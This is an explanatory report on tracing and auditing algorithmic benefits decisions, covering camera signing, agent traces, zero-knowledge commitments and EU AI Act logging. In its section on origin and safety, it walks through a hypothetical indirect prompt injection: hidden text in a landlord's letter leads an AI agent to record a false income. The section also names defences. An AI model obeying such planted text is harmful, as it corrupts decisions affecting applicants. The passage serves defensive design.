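Hashes alone aren't enough to trace a figure along this chain, because organisations convert data as well as pass it on. Suppose the tax office holds the applicant's annual income, 16,800, and the agency's program divides it by 12. The resulting 1,400 has a different hash from the 16,800, so the record must describe the calculation well enough for someone to repeat it. If the program wrongly treated the income as seven months' earnings, it would divide by 7 and get 2,400. Every stored figure would be genuine, and only the record of the calculation would reveal the mistake.

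Singh and colleagues observe that people tend to lose track of data once it passes from one piece of software, organisation or jurisdiction to another. For example, if an outside payroll company emails the employer a spreadsheet, the tax office's record may begin with the employer's report and not mention the payroll company. People lose track of the data's effects in the same way. A reading from one faulty sensor can disrupt distant systems long afterwards, with nothing to connect the disruption to the sensor.

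What the records miss also depends on how they are made. Developers can build recording into each application, which keeps the records focused but captures only what the developers thought of. The operating system can instead record every flow of data between the programs running on it. This misses less, but it produces a huge volume of records and covers only the machines where the recording software is installed. Neither method captures why a staff member overrode a score, so someone has to write down the reason.

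Organisations may also be reluctant to keep honest records, since the records could make them liable. Singh and colleagues call for attestation and secure logging to address this, though they present decision provenance as an idea for further research rather than a working system. In the benefits case, the most useful step would be double-entry logging, where both the sender and the receiver record every transfer.

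### Signing at the source

A signature from the original source would let the agency check a figure without trusting everyone who handled it on the way. Camera makers have tried this on a large scale, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard's signed records are called Content Credentials, and with a camera they work like this:

1. The camera takes a picture and hashes it.
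2. It puts the hash in a record with statements about the picture, such as when and where someone took it and with which device.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file.
4. Editing software can add further signed records that describe each change, including any use of AI.
5. A viewer's software checks the signatures, compares the picture with the hash, and checks that the signer's certificate comes from an approved authority.

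The coalition used to maintain the list of approved authorities unofficially and internally. Any certificate authority that meets published requirements can now apply to join the list (C2PA, 2025). A similar list covers the services that timestamp signatures.

The history in these records can have gaps. If someone crops a picture with software that doesn't support the standard, the next program's signature implicitly certifies the crop. When someone combines several pictures, the software checks each one's credentials as it adds the picture and records the result. Later viewers usually can't repeat the check because the finished file doesn't contain the originals. They have to trust the software's record, much as the agency trusted Monday's check of the applicant's income.

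The larger limit, which C2PA acknowledges in its explainer, is that provenance information alone can't show whether content is true. Someone can use a camera that hasn't been tampered with to photograph a staged scene. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* narrows this gap a little by testing whether the camera was pointed at a real, three-dimensional subject or at a picture on a screen. But Sony says it verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what the photo shows are true. For the applicant, a signed photograph of a payslip would prove only that somebody had photographed a piece of paper. The employer's signature on the pay figure itself would be much better evidence of what the applicant earns.

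### The Nikon case

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, saying the function was meant to protect people from falsified images. Photographers requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Within about a week Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, had got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how he did it. He used a Z6III that couldn't sign pictures to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then moved the memory card to a Z6III that could, and set that camera to overlay a new exposure on the first picture. He took the new exposure with the lens cap on, so it added nothing to the picture. The camera signed the result, and an online verification tool accepted it.

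A few weeks later, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he generated an image of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's file format and passed it through the same multiple-exposure mode. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the image, even though no camera had taken it.

Horshack misused a standard camera function, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports. He didn't have to break the signature algorithm or steal a key, because the camera would sign any picture that reached the signing step. The signature correctly showed that a certified Z6III had signed the picture, but viewers would have taken it to mean that the camera had photographed the scene.

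A tax office could make the same mistake if its program signs whatever is in the database. Anyone who can edit the database could then get a valid signature on 2,400 without access to the key. The employer's payroll system would be a better place to sign, because fewer people could alter the figure before it was signed, but signing there still wouldn't stop the clerk from typing 2,400.

An agency that gets used to signed figures may also start to distrust anything unsigned. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and it warns against assuming that unsigned material is less trustworthy. The applicant's unsigned bank statement could be right when the tax office's signed figure is wrong.

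### Withdrawing a source

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Later that month it told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because nothing in the signatures distinguished their pictures from Horshack's.

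Revoking the certificates didn't immediately stop the problem. PetaPixel reports that cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The common verification tools also didn't check for revocation unless the user told them to. When users turned the check on, Horshack's pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of one such tool to make the check automatic. Nikon couldn't make that change itself, so it depended on other people's software to enforce the revocation.

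Revocation is less drastic when investigators know when a source became unreliable. Suppose a thief stole the tax office's signing key on 10 June. The agency can still rely on figures signed in May if an independent service timestamped them, which prevents the thief from backdating a forgery. The C2PA standard supports this approach by allowing a revocation to apply to only some of a signer's signatures, according to their timestamps. This couldn't have saved the genuine Nikon pictures from revocation, because the flaw had been there since the launch.

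C2PA also lets the signing device check whether its certificate is still valid and attach the result to the file. For a Nikon picture taken on 1 September, the result would have been "valid", because nobody had yet reported the flaw. An agency that relies on signed data should therefore check for revocation when it uses the data, and again if someone appeals.

### Finding the decisions that relied on it

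Once a source is known to be bad, the agency also has to correct the decisions it has already made. Say the tax office announces in September that reports from one payroll company were wrong between 3 and 17 March. If the agency's record of each decision includes the payroll company and the report that supplied the income, a search will find every affected decision. If the record lists only "tax office" as the source, the agency has to recheck every decision that used March earnings.

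The agency can then re-run the listed cases with corrected figures. The applicant's score rises from 0.61 to 0.74, which changes her refusal to an approval. Many other scores will change without crossing the 0.70 threshold, so those decisions can stand. A dishonest agency might leave awkward cases off the list, but a tribunal could detect this if the agency stores its log as a Merkle tree and flags each record by source, using Crosby and Wallach's method.

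Other organisations may need to know too. If a housing office copied the applicant's income from the agency, her rent subsidy could be wrong, and the agency's records would show the link only if it had logged the transfer. The agency might also have used the bad reports to calculate other figures, such as a typical income for her occupation that it uses to spot suspicious claims. The search has to cover those figures too, which is the practical reason for recording what a decision affects as well as what led to it.

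### What an AI agent's trace must include

The benefits model reads a fixed set of fields. An agency could instead give the case to an AI agent, in which a language model plans the work, looks things up and operates other software. Far more material can then affect the outcome, and nobody knows in advance what the agent will read.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and which evidence they use. A trace that followed their recommendations would include the following:

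| Input | What the trace should include | A problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's request, the operator's standing instructions, and the policies in force | Someone has added an instruction to refuse applicants with missing payslips |
| Retrieved pages | The search query, the passage found, its source, and which conclusions it supports or contradicts | The agent used last year's income limit |
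| Stored memory | Who or what wrote each note, when, on what evidence, and any later changes; which query recalled it, and what the agent then did with it | A guess from one case has become a "fact" in another |
| Tool results | The tool, the origin of each value sent to it, its permissions, its output and errors, and what used the output | The agent looked up the wrong reference number and got someone else's 2,400 |

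If an input is a retrieved web page, the trace needs to include the page's text, or a hash of the text and a copy kept elsewhere. The address alone isn't enough because the page may change.

Memory needs the most care because agents rewrite what they store. An agent might store an observation, such as "her payslip shows 1,400", and a guess, such as "she probably has a second job". If it saves both as plain sentences, a later reader can't tell which is which. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend labelling observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions separately. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicts between an old note and newer evidence.

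Even a complete trace doesn't show which inputs affected the decision. To find out whether the second-job note led the agent to recommend a refusal, an auditor has to re-run the case without the note, ideally several times. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions. Wang and colleagues therefore advise spending money on the ability to replay a case rather than on logging every word the model produces. An ordinary record of each step already shows which inputs the agent used, and finer logging wouldn't show which of them affected the decision.

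### Who can edit the trace

Wang and colleagues also looked for protection against tampering, but found no mention of tamper-evidence, signatures or attestation in the published descriptions of the trace systems they reviewed. As described, these systems write to logs that whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder, so the agency's own trace would be weak evidence in a dispute with the applicant.

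Wang and colleagues based this finding on what the systems' designers reported and didn't test the systems. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they could have missed some. Tamper-evident recorders for agents do exist, including Agent Flight Recorder and PunkGo, described in earlier sections. A fairer conclusion is that people who build tools for understanding agents have mostly not adopted methods that builders of secure logs have had for years.

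Combining the two raises a privacy problem. An agent's trace may contain medical letters, passwords and other people's records, so an agency has good reasons to delete parts that an auditor might need. Wang and colleagues suggest committing only to the trace's structure, which covers what steps happened, in what order, and how they were connected. An auditor could then detect a deleted or reordered step without seeing what the agent read. Because this wouldn't reveal a change from 1,400 to 2,400 inside a step, the agency should also publish a commitment to each input.

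### Why a known origin doesn't make content safe

Suppose the applicant's landlord sends the agency a letter confirming her rent. The letter has an instruction at the bottom, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to add 1,000 a month to her income. The agent obeys and records her income as 2,400. Its trace correctly identifies the letter and the landlord, who might have signed it. The trace will help an investigator afterwards, but knowing where the letter came from did not stop the agent from following the instruction.

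This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can mistake one for the other. Memory makes the attack worse because, if the agent saves "income is 2,400" as a note, the false figure can affect a decision weeks later, when the agent no longer reads the letter.

Whether content is safe depends on what the agent does with it. An agent can summarise the landlord's letter without harm, but it shouldn't use the letter to determine her income or choose who receives her file. Wang and colleagues describe several systems that enforce such limits. CaMeL keeps untrusted text from deciding which steps the agent takes. Fides labels data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and restricts where each kind can go. Agent-Sentry checks where the values in a sensitive action came from before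 the action goes ahead. All of these systems depend on knowing where each piece of data came from, which becomes difficult once the agent has summarised or reworded it, or merged it with older notes.

For something as important as income, the agency could avoid much of this difficulty by making the scoring program accept only figures signed by the tax office or confirmed by staff, whatever the agent had written in its notes. The landlord's hidden text could then no longer change the score by itself. The payroll clerk's 2,400 still could, because the tax office would have signed it in good faith. Staff would therefore also need the authority to accept the applicant's bank statement over a signed record.

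## How can affected people detect that a decision was altered?

By comparing their records, the agency, the cloud host and the tax office could expose many of the changes that might have cost the applicant her benefits. She has only a refusal letter. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and six co-authors describe evidence that an organisation could publish with each decision, so that outsiders can check the decision without seeing the organisation's secrets. They call their goal procedural regularity. It has four conditions:

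- the organisation used the same rule for every decision;
- it fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom it would be deciding about;
- anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision;
- nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choices.

### Commit first, prove later

In the benefits case, the protocol would work like this:

1. In January, before anyone applies, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule, which consists of the code, the model's weights and the threshold of 0.70. Call this commitment A.
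2. In March, the agency decides the applicant's case. It publishes commitment B, to the inputs it used, and commitment C, to the outcome, which is a score of 0.74 and an approval.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C.
4. It gives her the random numbers that open B and C, so that she can read her own inputs and outcome.

Outsiders see only the commitments and the proof, which reveal neither the rule nor the affected person's income. If she appeals, a tribunal can order the agency to open commitment A as well. The proof is practical for a small scoring model but still far too slow for a large language model's full answers.

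Each commitment needs its own secret random number, because incomes are almost as easy as scores to guess from a plain hash. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a design for recording tests of AI agents, uses a fresh 32-byte secret for each easily guessed value.

With commitments alone, the agency could publish a meaningless value in March and admit years later that it can't open it. The proof prevents this, because the agency can't produce the proof without knowing what is in the commitments. The agency could still destroy the random numbers afterwards. Kroll and co-authors suggest that an oversight body could then punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file, as US federal courts may do when a party deliberately loses electronic evidence.

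### Why the random choices must be fixed too

Kroll and co-authors tried their ideas on the US Diversity Visa lottery, which as of 2017 awarded 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. A computer put the entries from each part of the world in random order, and the State Department took winners from the top of each list. Some entrants suspected that the government picked people it favoured. Winners could face reprisals at home from people who thought they had secretly helped the United States.

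The lottery had already failed publicly in May 2011, when the State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) declared that year's results void because a computer error had kept them from being a fair, random selection. More than 90% of the winners had registered in the first two days, according to an official quoted in iTnews' *Random bug kills US visa lottery*. About 22,000 people lost places they thought they had won, and IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained* reports that some of them sued without success. Geisel's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) recounts that the department then ran the lottery again.

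The department had good reason to repeat that draw, but an operator who can repeat a draw in private can also choose the winner. If a friend of the operator has a 1% chance in each draw, the friend has a 95% chance of winning at least one of 300 secret draws. A computer could run these in minutes, and the operator could then publish a draw the friend won and delete the others.

Publishing the lottery program wouldn't expose tampering, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw and get the same result. Publishing the entrants' names would invade their privacy. The department running the lottery could publish anonymous entry numbers instead, but then it could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

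The redesign calculates all the random numbers from a single seed, so anyone with the seed can repeat the draw exactly. The operator mustn't be able to choose the seed, so the order of events matters:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its program and another to a random number of its own.
2. After entries close, it commits to the full list of entries.
3. At a public ceremony, somebody draws a second random number, for instance with numbered balls. The two numbers together determine the seed.
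4. The department runs the program and publishes the results, with a proof that the committed program, entries and seed produced them.

If the department could add or rearrange entries after learning the seed, it could work out which positions would win and put its friends there. Mixing numbers from several sources prevents one dishonest contributor from controlling the result, provided nobody can change a contribution after seeing the others. Kroll and co-authors cite an attack by an insider, an employee of a US lottery association who installed software on the machine that made the draws and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

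The department could still invent entrants and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked. Someone also has to inspect the program, since a valid proof wouldn't have exposed the 2011 error. It would have shown only that the faulty program ran as committed.

The benefits model always gives the same score for the same inputs, so it doesn't need a seed. An AI agent that chose its words partly at random would need one, because otherwise staff could run it repeatedly until it recommended a refusal.

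### Five attacks on one decision

Suppose the agency adopts the protocol and also signs a receipt for every application as it arrives. The applicant's receipt has her case number, a hash of her form, on which she declared an income of 1,400, and the date by which the agency must log a decision. She keeps the receipt and a copy of the form. Her software can then ask four questions, and the answers depend on what the adversary did:

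| Attack | Is the rule the one from January? | Is the proof valid? | Does the committed outcome match what the agency did? | Do the committed inputs match her receipt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the stored decision later | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| The agency uses a threshold of 0.80 for her alone | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone changes her income before the agency commits to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
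| Nobody logs her case | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | **No entry for her case number** |
| A member of staff overrides the score | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |

In April someone changes her file from "0.74, approved" to "0.64, refused", and her payments stop. Commitment C opens only to 0.74. The agency could make a new commitment to 0.64, but it couldn't prove that the January rule gives 0.64 on her inputs. An inclusion proof would also show that the original commitment is in the log.

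Suppose an agency applies a special threshold of 0.80 to one person and refuses them for scoring 0.74. To prove that refusal, the agency has to commit to a second rule. Anyone can see that this commitment differs from the one used for everyone else, without learning either threshold. Organisations do swap rules after approval. Kroll and co-authors report that in many parts of the United States, officials ran updated, uncertified software on voting systems instead of the certified version.

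A cleverer adversary would hide the exception inside the January rule. The rule could set the threshold at 0.70 for most people and 0.80 for women born in May who live in her postcode. She might be the only applicant who fits, and all four answers in the table would still be "yes". Committing to the rule before anyone applies makes this harder, but a benefits agency already knows many of the people who will apply again. Someone with the authority to read the rule has to check it for such clauses before the agency starts using it.

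If someone changes an applicant's income from 1,400 to 2,400 before the agency makes commitment B, the agency can still honestly prove that the approved rule gives 0.61. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) states that a false record can pass every check that looks only at the record. The applicant therefore has to compare the record with something outside it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people contesting a decision should be able to see the values the system used about them and try a limited number of alternatives. The applicant could then see the 2,400, enter 1,400 instead and get 0.74.

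If she had no receipt, the agency could reply that she had declared 2,400 herself. The receipt lets her show that she entered 1,400 on the form, so the agency has to explain where the other figure came from. She still needs payslips or bank statements to prove that 1,400 is correct.

If nobody logs a person's application, every check on the log still succeeds because the proofs for the other cases are all valid. When she asks for her record, the agency can say that she never applied. A signed receipt for the application disproves this. Once the deadline for logging a decision has passed, the receipt is also evidence that the agency broke its promise to log one.

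In the override case, the system logs 0.74 and an approval, but a member of staff sends a refusal. The log is accurate, so the change can be found only by comparing the log with the letter. She gets the same four answers as she does with the edited record, and she can't tell from them whether someone tampered with the file or lawfully overruled the model.

The agency can't settle this with a zero-knowledge proof, because a human judgement isn't a program that someone can rerun. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that people find it harder to contest decisions when a human makes the final decision, since they also need to know how that person used the model's recommendation. The agency should therefore log an override as a separate decision, with the official's name, the power they used and their reasons.

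Brandes argues that the official has to record the reasons when making the decision, because a later reader can't distinguish reasons written afterwards from excuses. A form with compulsory fields isn't enough. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each with a single defect. A standard format check rejected every version with a required field missing, but none of the others.

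### What these attacks require

Robust traceability has to meet five requirements if it is to expose all of these attacks and put the decision right:

- The agency commits to its rule before it knows the cases, so that it can't write a threshold of 0.80 after seeing a score of 0.74.
- It makes a durable record of each decision before the decision takes effect.
- The applicant, or someone she trusts, holds a receipt that the agency can't change.
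- Outsiders can check that the list of cases is complete and contains no invented ones.
- Someone with the power to order a remedy acts when a check fails.

### Recording the decision before acting on it

Many systems send out a decision first and write the log entry in the background, because this is faster. If the computer crashes in between, the decision has taken effect but its log entry is lost. An insider could cause such a crash deliberately. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures the overhead of closing this gap, using a prototype that signs a receipt for each decision.

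The receipt includes the request's identifier, commitments to the request and to the record, the record's number in the log, and a field for whether the computer has finished writing the record to permanent storage. In the fast mode, the prototype returns the receipt before the write is complete and marks the record as not yet durable. In the slow modes, it waits. On an Apple computer with four requests in progress at a time, the results were:

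| Mode | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Under 0.001 ms | About 1.7 million |
| Signed receipt, record not yet durable | 0.14 ms | About 27,200 |
| Signed receipt, durable record | 16 ms | About 240 |

Waiting for storage made recording more than a hundred times slower. Handling more requests at once didn't help, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight requests in progress, the typical delay rose to 32 ms. Beshane tested a simple text-matching rule on one machine, so a full AI service might perform differently.

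Recording every decision durably would constrain a chatbot company that handles thousands of requests a second. A benefits agency has no good reason to use the fast mode, because it could record 10,000 decisions durably in about 40 seconds, and no applicant would notice a 16 ms delay in a letter that takes days to arrive.

The receipt could also be a condition for the next step. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each completed action produces a signed receipt, and a later action can require that receipt before it goes ahead. The program that prints letters could print a refusal only if the decision was already in the log. An official could still type a refusal by hand, so the rule that unlogged refusals are invalid would still be needed.

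### Receipts and the full list of cases

A receipt lets its holder demand the matching record and a proof that the record is in the log. The receipt works only if she has her own copy, since an agency that kept all the receipts on its website could edit them along with everything else. She might forward her copy to an adviser or a relative. If she fears that the agency won't issue a receipt, she could submit her form through a tribunal or ombudsman that timestamps the form's hash and sends the form on to the agency.

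According to Beshane, the prototype's receipts don't stop the operator from leaving out records before grouping them into a signed Merkle tree, showing different people different versions of the log, or restoring an old copy from before an embarrassing decision. This tampering can be detected only if somebody presents a receipt or outside witnesses are watching the log.

The agency can't prove that its log is complete if it alone writes the log, according to a result by Zhao and colleagues that Brandes cites. Numbered receipts help, because if the agency has issued receipts up to number 10,000 and the log contains 9,999 cases, someone can ask about the gap. An auditor can also collect receipts from applicants and look for each one in the log. To find invented cases, the auditor has to pick entries from the log and confirm that each belongs to a real person who applied.

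### How many decisions to check

An auditor who can't investigate every case can investigate a random sample. If an adversary has altered m of N decisions, each check misses with probability 1 − m/N. The chance that k checks find at least one altered decision is therefore:

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 100 of 10,000 decisions were altered, an auditor who checks 300 at random will find at least one altered decision about 95% of the time. This figure is calculated as if the auditor could pick the same case twice, and avoiding repeats raises the chance slightly.

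*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* applies the same reasoning to files stored on someone else's server. Spot checks are still weak protection for a single applicant. If the adversary altered only her decision, 300 checks would find it 3% of the time. The paper also proposes storing redundant data, from which the owner can repair a few lost blocks. That could restore an edited record, but it could not correct a decision that was wrong when the agency first stored it.

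The formula also assumes that altered cases are as likely to be in the sample as any others. This assumption fails if the agency leaves applicants to check their own decisions. Suppose 3% of applicants do so, again 300 people. If the 100 victims are as likely to check as everyone else, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. But an adversary could choose victims who speak little of the language, have no adviser or are seriously ill. If only one in a thousand such people checks, the chance drops to 1 − 0.999^100, or less than 10%, even if 300 other people still check.

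People who gain from tampering won't report it either. Kroll and co-authors point out that self-checking can't deal with departures from the rule that favour the person checking, such as an approval bought with a bribe.

An independent auditor should therefore choose cases at random from the full list, after the agency has committed to its decisions and with a seed the agency couldn't predict. For each case, the auditor has to verify the proof and also contact the applicant and check evidence of their income, because the proof would be valid even if the income had been falsified.

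### People who can't verify a proof

Few benefits applicants know what a zero-knowledge proof is, and Kroll and co-authors accept that most people are poorly equipped to review a computer's decision even with full access to it. An app could check the rule and the proof for them, just as browsers check certificates for people who have never heard of certificates. The applicant would then only have to confirm that the details are the ones they gave and that the decision is the one they received, which takes no mathematics and is easier for them than for anyone else.

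The app that checks the proof has to come from someone other than the agency, because a person who relies on a green tick on the agency's own website is still trusting the agency. An advice charity, an ombudsman and a newspaper could each run a checker, and one honest checker is enough to expose an invalid proof. Because the proofs are public, they could check everyone's decisions, not just those of people who ask for help.

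*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed for people who can't check anything. US judges can order technology companies to give investigators a user's data, and the orders are often secret. The company may be forbidden to tell the user, who therefore can't object. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

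In the proposed system, the public does the checking:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, with the date when its secrecy ends.
2. The investigators post a commitment to their request for data, and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, and a proof that it kept to the order.

A forged order would match no judge's commitment, so the investigators couldn't produce a valid proof. Each proof was 287 bytes. The simpler proofs took a few seconds or more to make and a few milliseconds to check. Investigators could also prove that their request matched one of 1,000 orders without revealing which, and checking that proof took about a third of a second.

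Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't make the ledger match real events. Their system relies partly on each party seeing what the other does. If investigators send a request without logging it, the company knows and can tell the judge. If investigators and the company collude, both can post nothing, and the only safeguard left is a judge who asks for the ledger entries when prosecutors use the data in court. The benefits applicant is better placed because she takes part in the process herself. An agency and its host could agree to omit her case, but they can't take back a receipt she already has.

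Delegated checking also requires trust in how the proof system was set up. Frankle and colleagues used a type of proof that needs a set of public keys, generated once from random numbers. Anyone who knows those numbers can prove false statements. They recommend that several institutions generate the keys together, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest and destroys its share of the random numbers. If the agency generated the keys alone, it could produce a false proof that the applicant scored 0.64, and every checker would accept the proof.

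### A rule can be followed exactly and still be unjust

If the January rule is to refuse everyone from a poor neighbourhood, the agency can publish a valid proof for every refusal. Kroll and co-authors say that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy. The protocol could even make matters worse, because it lets an agency prove that it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret from people who might object to it.

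Secrecy is sometimes justified. For example, tax cheats would benefit from knowing exactly what triggers an audit. A benefits agency seems to have much less reason to hide its threshold, and publishing the rule along with the commitment would avoid most of this problem. If the rule stays secret, an oversight body has to be able to read it.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also demonstrate some aspects of fairness. For example, an agency could prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if the form had listed a different gender. This doesn't rule out discrimination through other details correlated with gender, such as how long someone has held a job.

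Unfairness of that kind can often be detected only by comparing results for many people. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes how the US regulator for employment discrimination showed, by examining many applicants' results together, that a company's hiring software was filtering out people over 55. A complete and reliable list of decisions would give investigators similar evidence, even when the agency had followed its rule every time.

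### Getting the decision corrected

Stewart examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about decisions made with algorithms. Among the cases that had ended, people who got no access to the evidence won 1 of 11, while people with full or partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart attributes much of this gap to selection, since people with strong cases may be more likely both to get evidence and to win. The study doesn't cover the many people who never brought a case.

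Evidence didn't always help. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because a US law shields platforms from liability. Stewart also describes challenges that nominally succeed but produce no correction, such as when a bureau admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. The applicant could likewise have a receipt for 1,400 and a committed input of 2,400 but still receive no money.

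Each failed check should therefore have a consequence that doesn't depend on the agency's goodwill. If the committed outcome is an approval and no official recorded a lawful override, the tribunal could order payment from the original date. If the applicant's receipt and the committed inputs disagree, it could order a fresh decision using figures the applicant has seen. If the applicant has a receipt but the agency logged no decision by the deadline, it could order interim payments until the agency decides. Some interim payments would go to ineligible people, but the agency could limit these by logging its decisions on time.

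## What records does the law require, and who may see them?

A tribunal can correct a decision only if the records still exist and someone outside the agency may read them. If the benefits agency is in the European Union, both matters fall mainly under the AI Act, a 2024 law whose strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists deciding who qualifies for public benefits as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the vendor is the *provider* and the agency is the *deployer*.

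The Act's logging duties don't apply yet. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

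The duties apply to systems already in service before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the agency starts using its model in November 2027 and the vendor doesn't change the design, the agency could go without the required logs until August 2030. A private lender with an equally old model would have no deadline as long as its design also stayed the same. Anyone who relies on this exception ought to be able to show that the design hasn't changed. Dated hashes of the model's files would help, but the exception doesn't require them.

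### What the Act requires

| Article | Who must do what | For how long | Who may see the result | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider builds a system that can log events automatically | The system's lifetime | Depends on Articles 19 and 26 | Not mentioned |
| 15 | The provider makes the system resistant to attack | No retention period | Authorities checking compliance | Implied at most |
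| 18 | The provider keeps technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market | National authorities | Not mentioned |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls | At least six months | Authorities that give reasons for their request | Not mentioned |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs it controls | At least six months | Authorities, with which the deployer must cooperate | Not mentioned |
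| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person affected | No retention period | The affected person, who gets the explanation only | Not mentioned |

Article 12 does not specify exactly what most logs must contain. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, they must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or that changes its purpose. Switching to a different model might well qualify, but raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 might not. The article does not specifically require logs to record the threshold, a hash of the weights or the income the model read.

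The law sets a minimum list of records only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. But if an insider suppressed a match before the system logged it, the list wouldn't require the system to keep the input.

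No such rule requires the log of a benefits decision to name the official who overrode the score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. A court could read Article 12 differently, but the paper's reading fits the override case well, since every technical entry there is correct.

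Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to requiring protection against tampering. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording, which requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also have ways to prevent and detect poisoned training data and poisoned models. A regulator could reasonably conclude that this requires signed weights or protected logs. But the wording is aimed at outsiders, so it applies poorly to an administrator who has a valid password and even less well to an agency that edits its own file.

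Article 73 protects evidence directly. While investigating a serious incident, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause without first telling the authorities. The rule doesn't mention logs.

### Six months and ten years

The vendor must keep documents about the system for ten years, but its logs may be deleted after six months. An applicant who appeals in the seventh month could find a full description of the model the agency was supposed to use but no record of what actually ran on the day of the decision. Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose, so an agency whose decisions people can challenge for years should arguably keep its logs for at least that long. The Act doesn't state this explicitly, and it lets data protection law shorten the period.

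A second gap is that both retention duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and a cloud host that merely rents out servers may be neither. Yet the host holds the log that would show a swapped model. A host that substantially modified the system would become a provider under Article 25, but someone would first have to discover the modification. The agency therefore has to secure these logs by contract, preferably with the host sending a copy of each entry as it is made.

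### Who gets access

The market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can see far more than the applicant can. According to Osborne Clarke, they can have full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. They can read source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover everything they obtain.

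Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain the same kinds of records when their work requires it. Under the Omnibus, they request the records from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the vendor or agency if it doesn't have them. These bodies keep any separate powers to ask the vendor or agency directly.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. An order at the start of a dispute would stop a six-month deletion schedule from destroying the evidence. The power applies to the systems the Office supervises, which are mostly AI products from companies that also built the underlying model, and AI within very large online platforms. The Office would not normally supervise the benefits agency's scoring model.

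The applicant has much weaker rights. The agency must tell her that it uses a high-risk system on her, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page describes her right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle her to the log, the inclusion proof or the model's hash. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can get the logs, but its confidentiality duties may prevent it from showing them to her. Companies that the AI Office investigates, by contrast, have a limited right to see its file.

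Article 86 is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. Its effect before December 2027 is doubtful because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. An agency could also argue that the exception for older systems covers the whole Act, including Article 86.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. In the case of the doctored income, an explanation could let her do that if it gave the number 2,400, but not if it mentioned only "household income".

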